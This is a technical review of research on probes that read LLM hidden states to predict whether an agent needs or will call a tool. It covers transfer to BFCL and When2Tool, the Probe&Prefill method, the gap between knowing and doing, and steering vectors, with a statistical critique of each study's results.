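The need probe for GPT-OSS agrees with the reference exactly as often as the constant rule would. Relative to that rule, each correct "no tool" output adds one agreement and each incorrect one removes one, so about half of the probe's "no tool" outputs must be correct. The probe's balanced accuracy depends on how many "no tool" outputs it gave, which is unknown.

| Share of BFCL steps with output "no tool" | Tool steps identified | No-tool steps identified | Balanced accuracy |
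|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 97% | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 94% | 41% | 67% |
| 15% | 91% | 61% | 76% |
| 24.6% | 86% | 100% | 93% |

Every row of this table is consistent with 87.7% agreement. The rows range from a probe that has learned nothing applicable to BFCL to one that identifies every step that doesn't need a tool and works far better than it did on Nemotron.

The probe behaved differently on the two datasets. If it had identified the same share of each class on BFCL as on Nemotron, its agreement would have been 74.3%. It must have identified at least 86% of the BFCL steps that need a tool, compared with 74.0% on Nemotron. BFCL's requests may make the need more obvious, or the new format may have raised the probe's output on every step, including those that need no tool. In the one BFCL episode with published probabilities, all five steps need a tool and the need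 probe outputs between 0.767 and 0.997 on each, which fits both explanations.

Gemma's SAE probe agreed with the reference on 77.7% of steps, about ten points less than the constant rule. Its balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 44% to 87%. At most 36% of its "no tool" outputs were right. Gemma calls a tool at nearly every step, so almost all of these outputs would be warnings against a call, which makes the probe unsuitable for blocking calls on BFCL at its original threshold. It might still rank the steps well enough to work at another threshold, but the paper gives no AUROC for BFCL.

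Tatsat and Shater conclude that thresholds need recalibration on a new set of tools. But the rates they cite just before this conclusion, 56.3% and 98.5% unnecessary calls, describe the agents' actions, not the probes' outputs. An agent can call too many tools even when the probe's threshold is set correctly. The probes may well need new thresholds, but showing this would require data on their outputs.

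### "No tool" means something different on BFCL

BFCL's steps without a call are also an odd test of whether a tool is needed. Patil and colleagues designed the benchmark to test whether a model can abstain as well as whether it can call a function. If the count above is right, in 400 of the 412 turns that expect no call, the benchmark has withheld a function or the user has left out a parameter. The request still needs a tool, but the agent can't make the correct call yet.

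In the published Nemotron trace about company finances, the steps that need no tool come after the agent has already retrieved the information. A probe that perfectly learned to tell these steps from the ones that need a tool could still output "tool" on nearly every BFCL turn, because each turn begins with a new request. It would then agree with about 88% of the labels but get almost every "no tool" label wrong. It would detect when a tool is needed in the everyday sense, but not when a call is impossible. A probe that learned only whether the context ends with a request or a tool's output would produce the same result.

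Results for each category would help. The base category has only three steps without a call, so agreement there is almost no evidence of how the probe handles such steps. Nearly all the evidence on whether the probe can detect that the agent should not make a call is in the categories with a missing function or parameter.

### Do SAE features transfer better than raw hidden states?

On Nemotron, raw hidden states gave better need probes than SAE features for both backbones. On BFCL, the SAE probe agreed more often than the raw probe for GPT-OSS but less often for Gemma. The GPT-OSS SAE probe's agreement in this comparison was 87.6%, 0.1 percentage points below the figure in the main results.

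| Need probe | BFCL agreement | Agreement if it identified each class as well as on Nemotron | Possible balanced accuracy on BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, SAE | 87.6–87.7% | 74.3% | 50–93% |
| GPT-OSS, raw | 84.7% | 81.7% | 48–91% |
| Gemma, SAE | 77.7% | 73.8% | 44–87% |
| Gemma, raw | 81.9% | About 81% | 47–90% |

Tatsat and Shater treat this as a robustness check and don't claim that either representation is better. They keep the SAE because its features can be inspected. They are right to be cautious, because a base rate of 88% favours whichever probe outputs "tool" more often. The SAE probe's lead of about three points on GPT-OSS could come from better transfer or from a stronger bias towards "tool". The raw probes come closest to the agreement expected if performance were unchanged. This is consistent with successful transfer, but the ranges of possible balanced accuracy are almost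 as wide as for the SAE probes.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to doubt that either hidden states or SAE features will consistently work better for probes. It considers familiar concepts in new combinations. In its example, the training data combine concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, and the test combines 1 with 3. When the hidden state has fewer dimensions than there are concepts, a weighted sum that separated the training examples can fail on the new pair. SAEs don't solve the problem, because they fail to recover the underlying concepts. BFCL probably contains many new combinations of request, tool and format, but nobody has shown that this explains the probes' results there.

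### Catching missed calls

Tatsat and Shater see the need probe mainly as a way to catch calls that the agent should have made but didn't. In a replay of 760 held-out Nemotron episodes with GPT-OSS, the agent missed 34.2% of the calls it needed to make. When it did call, it named the right tool 90.8% of the time, so its main weakness was failing to call at all. The probe flagged about 75.5% of the missed calls.

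This is encouraging because the probe identified about the same share (74.0%) of all tool-requiring steps in the held-out test. If it had detected only the agent's intention to call, it should have done much worse on steps where the agent made no call.

The replay results don't include the number of false warnings, but it can be estimated from the other figures. The reported rates imply about 940 steps that needed no tool. If the probe wrongly outputs "tool" on 23% of them, as in the held-out test, it makes roughly 220 errors. Up to 72 of these could fall on steps where the agent made an unnecessary call, so they wouldn't trigger a warning about a missed call. That leaves about 150 to 220 false warnings and some 258 correct ones, so 54–64% of the warnings would be right. A rule that warned every time the agent made no call would be right only 28% of the time. On Nemotron, then, the probe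 has roughly twice the precision of this rule, but it fails to flag a quarter of the missed calls.

The same rule, warning on every step without a call, is much harder to beat on BFCL. GPT-OSS's error rates imply that 64% of these steps are mistakes, so the rule would catch every omission and be right 64% of the time. Tatsat and Shater say the need probe transfers best as a check for omissions, but they don't report how many missed calls it flagged on BFCL or how many of its warnings were false. Gemma missed only 0.2% of the calls, so there is almost nothing to catch.

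BFCL's labels may also overstate how wrong a missed call is. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that the simulated user follows a fixed script and can't answer questions, so an agent that asks for confirmation before deleting a file or placing an order fails the turn. In the base category, 322 of 734 turns require at least one such destructive call, and the reference never includes a request for confirmation. If the probe flags an agent's pause before one of these calls, the warning is correct by BFCL's labels but unhelpful to an operator who wants the agent to check.

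The most useful missing result is the need probe's two-by-two confusion matrix on BFCL, or even just the number of "no tool" outputs for GPT-OSS. Either would replace the range of 50–93% with a single balanced accuracy. The paper also lacks an AUROC for BFCL and two baselines: a text-only classifier trained on Nemotron and tested on BFCL, and a probe trained on BFCL itself. To test the claim about omissions, researchers would need the probe's outputs on the steps where GPT-OSS made no call. Tatsat and Shater could calculate everything except the two baselines from their existing outputs.

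### The risk probe on BFCL

BFCL has different tools from Nemotron, so Tatsat and Shater used their own rough mapping to assign them to the Nemotron risk tiers. The SAE probes matched the assigned tier on 46.6% of steps for GPT-OSS and 43.7% for Gemma. The raw probes did somewhat better, at 52.2% and 52.9%.

The paper doesn't give the share of BFCL steps in each tier, so we don't know how accurate it would be to always guess the most common tier. Kovalenko and Redchych's count allows a rough estimate. Of the 1,142 reference calls in the base category, 532 only read information, 268 change something without being destructive, and 342 are destructive. If the read-only calls are low risk, always answering "low" would be right on about 47% of calls. Their count uses a different labelling scheme and covers calls instead of steps, but the SAE probes show no sign of beating a constant answer, and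 the raw probes are at most a few points ahead of one.

The published trading episode shows the GPT-OSS probe rating every step high, although only one has a high reference tier.

| Expected tool | Reference tier | Probe's probability of "high" |
|---|---|---|
| place_order | High | 0.984 |
| get_order_details | Low | 0.668 |
| cancel_order | Medium | 0.812 |
| get_account_info | Low | 0.837 |
| create_ticket | Medium | 0.983 |

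Part of this failure may come from the labels. Kovalenko and Redchych ran all 128 BFCL functions in the benchmark's simulators, rather than relying on function names, to see which ones change anything. Two people and two language models then judged which changes are destructive, and a function counts as destructive if any of the four judged it so. By that standard, placing an order, cancelling an order and creating a ticket are all destructive, so the probe's "high" would be right on three of the five steps instead of one.

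The two people labeled creating a ticket as not destructive, while the two models labeled it as destructive because a ticket reaches support staff. A risk probe trained on one dataset's labels can agree less with another's only because the labelers defined "destructive" differently.

The probe would still be wrong on the two remaining steps with new labels, because looking up an order and viewing account details are harmless lookups under the Nemotron scheme. Tatsat and Shater report that the leading risk features, especially in Gemma, concern passwords, accounts and authentication, and they suggest that the probe picks up signs of consequence from the surrounding context. This could explain the episode, since mentions of accounts and orders may raise the probe's output at every step of a trading conversation, including the lookups. A confusion matrix over all the BFCL steps, with tiers based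 on what each function does, would separate the probe's errors from those of the keyword scheme.

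## Does a probe for tool need carry over to new tasks?

Tatsat and Shater's result on BFCL is hard to interpret because about 88% of the steps needed a tool and the paper gave no AUROC. Sun and colleagues avoid both problems. They trained probes on their own benchmark, When2Tool, which has a more even mix of tasks that do and don't need a tool. They then ran one probe unchanged on six question-answering datasets and published its AUROC on each. The probe's margin over guessing was about 88% of the margin achieved by probes trained on those datasets. It may be relying partly on cues to how hard a question looks, and the test covers one model and one kind of tool.

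### The benchmark and its labels

When2Tool has 18 simulated environments, each with its own tools. Fifteen pose tasks that usually take a single call, and three chain together three calls that depend on one another. The environments fall into three categories:

- Computational scale covers arithmetic, statistics, combinatorics, matrices and prime numbers.
- Knowledge covers general facts, historical dates, game rules, hashes and ciphers.
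- Execution covers procedures that are easy to understand but easy to get wrong, such as tracing code or finding a free slot among many meetings.

Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. In the calculator environment, easy tasks use numbers up to 40, medium tasks, like the running example, use three-digit numbers, and hard tasks use numbers up to a trillion. Hard knowledge tasks are often about made-up things, such as the year of the "Accord of Velmorath", so a model can find the answer only with the tool.

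Without tools, the six models' average accuracy was 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium tasks and 15.5% on hard ones. The labels are based on each model's own failures, so they differ a lot between models. Qwen3 1.7B failed 77% of the test tasks, while Qwen3 32B failed 42%.

For each model, Sun and colleagues joined the hidden states from all layers at the last prompt token into one vector and trained a linear probe on 900 single-call tasks. The vector has between 59,392 and 663,552 numbers, depending on the model, so they penalised large weights heavily. They tested each probe on 2,250 new tasks from the same 15 environments.

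| Model | Tasks needing a tool (all 18 environments) | Probe accuracy | AUROC | AUROC with 90 training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 77% | 84.7% | 0.894 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 48% | 87.7% | 0.948 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3 14B | 50% | 89.2% | 0.957 | 0.882 |
| Qwen3 32B | 42% | 88.5% | 0.952 | 0.887 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 84.9% | 0.927 | 0.823 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 87.2% | 0.936 | 0.826 |

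The base rate can't explain these results. A probe that always gave the same answer would be right about 77% of the time for Qwen3 1.7B and 50–58% of the time for the other models.

### Probe&Prefill

Models often call tools they don't need. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. To reduce this, Sun and colleagues developed Probe&Prefill, which uses the probe's output to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. If the predicted probability that a tool is needed is below a threshold, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then continues the reply, and can still do the opposite of what the first sentence says.

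At a threshold of 0.5, the method cut tool calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Sun and colleagues' project page gives an older figure of 48%, which may be a misreading of the average drop of 0.48 calls per task.

The change in accuracy differed widely between models, with a 9.8-point drop on Llama 3.1 8B and a 5.2-point gain on Llama 3.3 70B. The 70B model made between 2,804 and 2,976 tool calls at every probe threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, compared with 4,377 by default. The probe's decisions therefore explain little of the reduction in calls on this model. Adding either kind of opening sentence seems to have been enough to produce it.

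On Qwen3 4B, the probe provides useful information. Sun and colleagues kept the opening sentences but replaced the probe with other ways of choosing between them. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% when they asked the model whether it could solve the task alone, and 85.6% when they used the probability that the model's first token would open a tool call.

### Held-out environments

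The first transfer test uses only tasks from When2Tool. For each category, Sun and colleagues trained a probe on three of the five single-call environments and tested Probe&Prefill on all five. On all six models, the curves of accuracy against number of calls were close to those of the ordinary probe. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probe learns general signals rather than shortcuts specific to an environment.

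The average accuracy over all five test environments is weak evidence that the probe carries over to new tasks, because three of the five were also in the training data. If accuracy fell by 20 points on the two new environments and stayed the same on the other three, the average would fall by only 8 points. Reporting results for the two new environments separately would show any loss in full.

The curves also measure the whole system, including how the model responds to the opening sentence. Llama 3.3 70B behaves almost identically at every threshold, so even a bad probe would produce a similar curve. An AUROC on the held-out environments would measure the probe alone.

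The new environments also get harder in the same way as the others in their category. Most computation tasks get harder as the numbers grow, and most execution tasks as the list, schedule or program gets longer. A probe that had learned only to detect big numbers could therefore do well in a new computation environment. A stricter test would train on two categories and test on the third. Sun and colleagues could also have tested transfer on the three-call environments, but they trained new probes for them on 180 tasks. Those probes reached AUROCs of 0.804–0.966, so the recipe transferred to a new kind of task.

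### Six question-answering datasets

The stronger test uses open-ended factual questions and a search tool. Sun and colleagues applied the When2Tool probe for Qwen3 4B to six datasets without retraining it. Most questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA require one fact, while questions in the other four datasets require combining several. For comparison, they trained a new probe on half of each dataset and tested both probes on the other half.

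| Dataset | Test questions | When2Tool probe | Probe trained on the dataset | Retained signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 250 | 0.731 | 0.746 | 94% |
| TriviaQA | 250 | 0.787 | 0.835 | 86% |
| HotpotQA | 250 | 0.742 | 0.798 | 81% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 250 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bamboogle | 63 | 0.675 | 0.802 | 58% |
| MuSiQue | 250 | 0.695 | 0.640 | 139% |
| Average AUROC | | 0.739 | 0.771 | 88% |

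The last column isn't in the paper. Its values are relative to the probe trained on each dataset, and its bottom row is calculated from the two average AUROCs.

The 88% is a rough figure. The retained signal rises to 95% without Bamboogle, which has only 63 test questions. Even if those questions were split equally between the classes, the 95% confidence interval around Bamboogle's AUROC would be about ±0.13. With 250 questions, the interval is still about ±0.06, wider than most of the differences between the two probes.

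The comparison probes are also weak. Each had at most 250 training questions, and on MuSiQue the transferred probe beat the one trained on that dataset. More labels would probably improve the comparison probes and lower the retained signal. The transferred probe kept only 53% of its margin on When2Tool, where it scored 0.948. Most of that drop seems to reflect how hard tool need is to predict on the new datasets, since the comparison probes also averaged just 0.771.

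All six datasets test factual knowledge, as did a third of When2Tool's training tasks. The result suggests that the probe transfers from a mixed benchmark to new factual questions. It doesn't show whether the probe would work on unfamiliar calculations, code, or the multi-step conversations in BFCL.

### Where the search savings come from

Sun and colleagues also report that Probe&Prefill cut search calls by up to 56% on these datasets without lowering accuracy. They used probes trained on each dataset, so this result is not evidence that the When2Tool probe can control searches on new data. They report only AUROC for that probe.

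Even the retrained probes may account for little of the reduction in searches. One of the paper's baselines, which uses no probe and only a prompt saying that tool use is mandatory, cut searches by 53–59% on the four multi-fact datasets.

| Dataset | Default | "Mandatory" prompt, no probe | Retrained probe, threshold 0.1 | Retrained probe, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 802 (26.0%) | 367 (26.0%) | 404 (28.8%) | 404 (28.8%) |
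| 2WikiMultihopQA | 670 (36.4%) | 312 (36.0%) | 337 (38.4%) | 297 (39.2%) |
| Bamboogle | 188 (25.4%) | 78 (30.2%) | 97 (33.3%) | 87 (34.9%) |
| MuSiQue | 829 (19.6%) | 362 (20.4%) | 471 (18.8%) | 431 (20.4%) |

Each cell gives the number of searches, with accuracy in brackets. At a threshold of 0.1, Probe&Prefill suggests a direct answer only when the probe is very confident, yet it already removes about half of the searches. By default the model searches about three times per question on these datasets, and both the prompt and the opening sentence seem to stop it from searching repeatedly. On three datasets, accuracy is 3 to 5 points higher with the probe than with the prompt, but 3 points is seven or eight questions out of 250. The best threshold was also chosen by its results on the test questions.

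The savings are smaller on the single-fact datasets, where repeated searching is less common. Probe&Prefill saved 20% of searches on TriviaQA with a 0.4-point loss in accuracy, and 6% on Natural Questions with a 2.8-point loss.

### Does the probe detect need or difficulty?

The When2Tool probe might detect that the model is about to fail, or it might detect features of the text that tend to accompany failure, such as long numbers and unfamiliar names. Either would work on the benchmark, but the second could stop working on a dataset where hard questions lack these features.

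Difficulty level alone can't explain the probe's score. For Qwen3 4B, a classifier given only each task's difficulty (easy, medium or hard) would have an AUROC of about 0.74, estimated from the model's accuracy at each level. The probe scored 0.948 overall and at least 0.906 within each level.

The probe could still be recognising the type of task. When2Tool's 15 single-call environments and three difficulty levels make 45 types, and a model may nearly always succeed on some and nearly always fail on others. For example, the easy level includes both adding 20 and 20 and recalling the MD5 hash of "hello". A probe that identified the type and learned its usual success rate could score well within each level without detecting whether the model can do a particular task. AUROCs within each of the 45 types would show whether the probe does more than this, but the paper doesn't report them.

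As a related control, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe on Qwen3 4B to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, regardless of whether the model had solved them, and used it in Probe&Prefill. It reached 82.2% accuracy with 0.469 calls per task, while the need probe reached 84.8% with 0.456. At another threshold, the difficulty probe reached 85.5% with 0.644 calls per task. Interpolating the need probe's results gives about 89% at that call rate. Labels based on the model's own failures therefore improve the controller, but difficulty labels alone produce a fairly good one. The comparison is slightly uneven because the difficulty probe was trained on 600 tasks instead of 900, with no medium ones. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't rule out a reliance on surface cues to difficulty.

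A probe for tool need could easily learn how hard a problem is for people instead of for the model, if the two mostly coincide in the training data. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is a real risk. It used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems whose difficulty for people is known from school students' results. Some probes were trained on hidden states before the answer to predict difficulty for students, and others to predict the model's own success rate. The rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering, was 0.83–0.87 for human difficulty and only 0.40–0.64 for the model's success. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) found the same pattern across 60 models.

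Linear probes can still partly predict a model's own success. On every model, their predictions correlated with success more strongly than those of a classifier using only word frequencies, which reached correlations of 0.25–0.47. The probes also predicted GPT-OSS 20B's failures better than the students' results did.

Extra reasoning weakened this signal. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning level from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, even though they used a separate probe for each level. For tool need, changing the reasoning level would also change the labels, because the model could solve more tasks alone. An operator who changes the reasoning level may therefore need a new probe, even for the same model and tasks.

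### Predicting correct answers from the question alone

If needing a tool means failing without it, a probe for tool need predicts whether the model can answer correctly on its own. Researchers have studied this prediction more on ordinary questions without tools, and have tested transfer more thoroughly in that setting.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained correctness probes on TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each probe measures where the hidden state at the end of the question falls along the line between the average state for correctly answered questions and the average for the rest. They compared the probes with a classifier trained on the same labels, whose only input was an embedding of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. The table shows the AUROC for each method, averaged over the six models.

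| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training dataset) | 0.776 | 0.807 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.749 | 0.657 |
| Countries of cities | 0.842 | 0.683 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.834 | 0.444 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.665 | 0.613 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.557 | 0.575 |

The text classifier did better on TriviaQA, but the hidden-state probe did better on new factual questions and simple arithmetic, often by a wide margin. The hidden states must therefore hold information about the model's chances of answering correctly that the text classifier did not capture, and this information transferred better than the text cues. This is good evidence that a probe for tool need could also transfer between factual datasets.

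On GSM8K, the probes trained on trivia performed close to chance for every model. Probes trained on GSM8K itself classified 65–67% of its questions correctly (chance appears to be 50% in these results), so the hidden states did hold a usable signal that the trivia probes missed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent success at recalling facts differently from success at mathematical reasoning. When2Tool mixes both kinds of task in training, which might help, but nobody has tested its probe on new reasoning problems.

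Probes trained on the narrower datasets, such as medals, transferred less reliably than those trained on TriviaQA, and their directions were mostly unrelated to one another. A narrow dataset probably lets a probe rely on cues that work only on that dataset, so When2Tool's variety should help probes trained on it transfer.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well such cues predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. They trained a classifier on the output of a 22.7-million-parameter text encoder. The encoder is far too small to store most of the answers and has no access to Llama's hidden states, yet the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. Much of its predictive power came from recognising subjects on which Llama does well or badly.

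In one dataset, ParaRel, they then put different subjects in the training and test sets. The text classifier's AUROC fell from 0.826 to 0.576, and that of a small neural-network probe on Llama's hidden states fell from 0.888 to 0.703. The probe lost almost half of its margin over guessing, but its lead over the text classifier doubled. An ordinary test split can therefore understate a probe's advantage over a text classifier.

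The When2Tool transfer test has no text baseline of this kind. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses the term "transfer floor" for the score of a text classifier transferred in the same way as the probe. In one test of probes for true and false statements, the floor was 0.50, while the published probes reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99. A When2Tool text classifier might also fall to chance on the six question-answering datasets, which would make the transferred probe's 0.739 much more impressive. If the classifier scored 0.70, most of the apparent transfer could come from wording.

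Results may also depend on the model. On balanced samples from PopQA, another set of factual questions, Kazei compared correctness probes with the best of several classifiers based on the question's text. The probes led by 24.9 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 4.4 for Qwen3 1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3 4B. Size doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen3 4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B. The question-answering transfer test used only a version of Qwen3 4B, so text cues could account for much of the probe's result there, and a probe on a Llama model might do better.

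Choosing the probe design that scores best on its own dataset may not improve transfer either. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a study of probes for a model's uncertainty, found that the kinds of features that did best in the original domain were different from those that did best in transfer. Sun and colleagues compared layers only on When2Tool's own test tasks, where a probe that joined all layers scored highest. On Qwen3 4B it scored 0.948, against 0.916 for the middle layer alone, but the middle layer might transfer as well or better.

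### How many labels retraining takes

If transfer fails, an operator can train a new probe, and on When2Tool this takes few labels. Probes trained on 90 tasks instead of 900 reached an AUROC of 0.81–0.89, and those trained on 225 reached 0.87–0.93. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that 160 questions were enough for robust performance, although matching the performance of the full training set took 2,560.

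Training a probe takes seconds on an ordinary processor. Most of the effort goes into the labels, because the model must attempt each task without tools and someone must check the answer. Labeling is easy for arithmetic and trivia, where the correct answer is already known, but harder for an agent that manages email or edits code. Labels based on ten runs per task, like those of Cheng and colleagues, would take ten times as many attempts.

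The figure of 90 labels also comes from a favourable case, because those labels cover the same 15 environments as the test, with about six tasks from each. On the question-answering datasets, probes trained on up to 250 labels reached only 0.640–0.835 and beat the transferred probe by an average of 0.03. Retraining would do little to improve the ranking on datasets like these.

A small set of labels may be more useful for choosing a new threshold. The trivia-trained probe for Ministral 8B ranked the questions about cities well, with an AUROC of 0.840, but its accuracy at the original threshold was 50.0%, no better than guessing. A probe and threshold trained on the city questions reached 77.4%. The transferred When2Tool probe could have the same problem, which wouldn't be visible in its published AUROCs. An operator could keep the probe's weights and reset the threshold with a few dozen labelled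 examples, but Sun and colleagues report no test of this.

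## Is recognising the need for a tool the same signal as deciding to call one?

The When2Tool probes estimate whether a model would fail without a tool, but an operator may also want to know whether the model is about to call one. Cheng and colleagues measured both on the same questions and found a mismatch between needing a tool and calling one on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of factual questions. A need probe could therefore transfer perfectly to a new dataset and still mispredict whether the model calls a tool there.

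### How often need and action disagree

Cheng and colleagues tested four models on 4,000 generated arithmetic problems, with a calculator available, and on TruthfulQA's 817 factual questions, with a search tool available. As before, a tool counts as needed if the model fails any of ten runs without it. The last two columns below aren't in the paper but are calculated from its counts.

| Model and dataset | Needed, not called | Called, not needed | Total mismatch | Questions with no call | Matthews correlation of need and action |
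|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, arithmetic | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 51% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 4B, arithmetic | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 82% | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 81% | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, arithmetic | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 72% | −0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B, TruthfulQA | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% | 64% | 0.06 |
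| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% | 73% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TruthfulQA | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% | 80% | 0.10 |

A perfect need probe would predict these models' calls with 46–74% accuracy. In seven of the eight rows, always predicting "no call" would be more accurate.

The errors also change direction between datasets. Qwen3 8B uses the calculator far too often but searches too rarely, while Qwen3 4B does the opposite, though less strongly. A single threshold change therefore can't turn a need probe into a predictor of calls, because the right correction for one dataset would be wrong for the other.

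Part of the mismatch comes from the strict definition of need. The average share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool fell from 34.7% to 26.2% when Cheng and colleagues used five runs instead of fifteen. But a looser definition wouldn't remove the mismatch on the 38.2% of arithmetic problems where Qwen3 8B called a calculator despite having answered correctly ten times without one.

### Two signals in the same hidden states

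Linear probes could decode both the need for a tool (need) and the decision to call one (action), but not equally well. In Llama 3.1 70B, Cheng and colleagues trained a probe for each label at every layer and each of the last five tokens of the question. The need probes reached a Matthews correlation of 0.4 at 86% of these layer-token pairs on arithmetic and 40% on TruthfulQA, while the action probes reached it at 99% and 90%, respectively. The four smaller models also had weaker need signals on TruthfulQA.

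Cheng and colleagues suggest that an arithmetic problem's difficulty is visible in the expression, while a factual question's wording reveals little about whether the model knows the answer. This would explain the gap, but it would also mean the arithmetic probe could succeed partly by detecting long expressions.

They then compared the directions of the two probes' weights using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In some middle layers, especially in the Qwen models on arithmetic, the two directions partly aligned. In the late layers, at the last token before the model's output, the cosine fell close to zero. In the final layer of the 70B model, it was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

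The need and action probes can track related signals even if the cosine between their weight vectors is near zero. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state always rise and fall together, and the need probe uses only the first while the action probe uses only the second. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles, yet the probes always agree. Correlating the two probes' outputs on new questions would be a better test. The mismatch in the models' behavior is stronger evidence that need and action differ, because it doesn't depend on the probes' weights.

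Cheng and colleagues compared the true need, the need probe's output and the model's action for each question to find where the mismatches arise. In most mismatches, the probe was right about need but the model acted otherwise. They call this a "knowing-doing gap", and it appeared even where the probe was very confident.

However, the need probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the need signal. The comparison also appears to include questions from the probe's training set, which would understate the probe's error rate. The evidence about action is stronger, because steering along the action probe's direction corrected 94.5–100% of the mismatched arithmetic decisions in two models, and 66.2–99.1% of those on TruthfulQA.

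When Cheng and colleagues asked models directly beforehand whether a tool was necessary, the answers on arithmetic had a correlation of only 0.07–0.23 with need. The extra question also altered the behavior it was meant to predict, changing whether the model called the calculator on 18–49% of problems.

### Forcing the model to follow a need probe

Cheng and colleagues also used the need probe to control the model. If the probe's output was "needed", they forced the token that opens a tool call; otherwise they blocked that token. Because the action then follows the probe, the remaining mismatch is essentially the probe's error rate on held-out questions.

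| Model and dataset | Mismatch before | Mismatch with the probe | Mismatch if the model never called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | About 14% |
| Qwen3 8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | About 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | About 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | About 28% |

The last column isn't in the paper and is calculated from the share of all questions that need a tool. For Qwen3 8B on arithmetic, removing the calculator would achieve most of the reduction in mismatch. For Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic, the probe does far better than always or never calling the tool. The probes were trained on the same datasets that the test questions come from, and the reported result is the mismatch, not whether the answers became more accurate.

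### Predicting the action before the model reasons

An operator who wants to predict calls can train a probe on whether the model actually calls a tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think* for two models that write out their reasoning before acting, Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B. One of their datasets was NVIDIA's When2Call, where the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. The other combined simple BFCL requests with requests that none of the available tools could handle.

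A linear probe predicted the final action before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and dataset and above 0.95 in three. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the AUROC dipped, but it was close to 1 by the end. Probes at the start and end gave the same prediction on more than 80% of examples. On the rest, the model may have changed its decision or the early probe may have been wrong, so a monitor that uses only the early state could miss some late changes.

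These scores come from probes trained separately for each benchmark, so they are evidence that the method works on both benchmarks, not that a probe transfers between them. The prompts may also contain easy cues. For example, When2Call's tool list is sometimes empty, and a probe could predict "no call" on those examples just by detecting the empty list.

Steering gave more direct evidence that the early state affects the decision. At the strongest settings, with reasoning on, adding the average difference between call and no-call states turned 21–79% of no-call examples into calls, and subtracting it turned 11–58% of calls into no-calls. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. In one case, a user asked Qwen3 4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play the song, while the steered model,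 after reasoning, set the volume to 100.

### A tool-call vector from one changed verb

Action probes would be more likely to transfer if models used the same direction for every decision to call a tool. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, looked for such a direction by changing one word in a coding request. Qwen3 8B tends to call a tool when asked to "write" a function and to answer in text when asked to "discuss" it. They collected 500 pairs of requests in which changing the verb reversed the decision, and averaged the difference in hidden states over 300 of them.

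Adding this vector at layer 24 made the model call a tool on all of the other 200 "discuss"-type prompts, and subtracting it stopped the model from calling one on all the "write"-type prompts. The researchers then tried the same direction elsewhere.

| New setting | Calls induced | Calls suppressed | Effect of a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, SQL and email tools | 100% | 100% | None |
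| τ²-Bench telecom conversations | 70.0% | 36.7% | 0.0% induced, 1.5% suppressed |
| Requests with no action verb | Not tested | 93.1% | 16.2% suppressed, at 1.5 times the strength |

The web, SQL and email prompts are an easy test, because they keep the layout of the coding prompts and the researchers adjusted the vector's length using examples from each new domain. τ²-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn agent conversations, is a much harder test, with contexts of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and 16 to 43 tools. The researchers did not adjust the vector for it. The vector's effect there was weaker but still far larger than a random vector's, which is good evidence that the decision has a component common to different tools and tasks.

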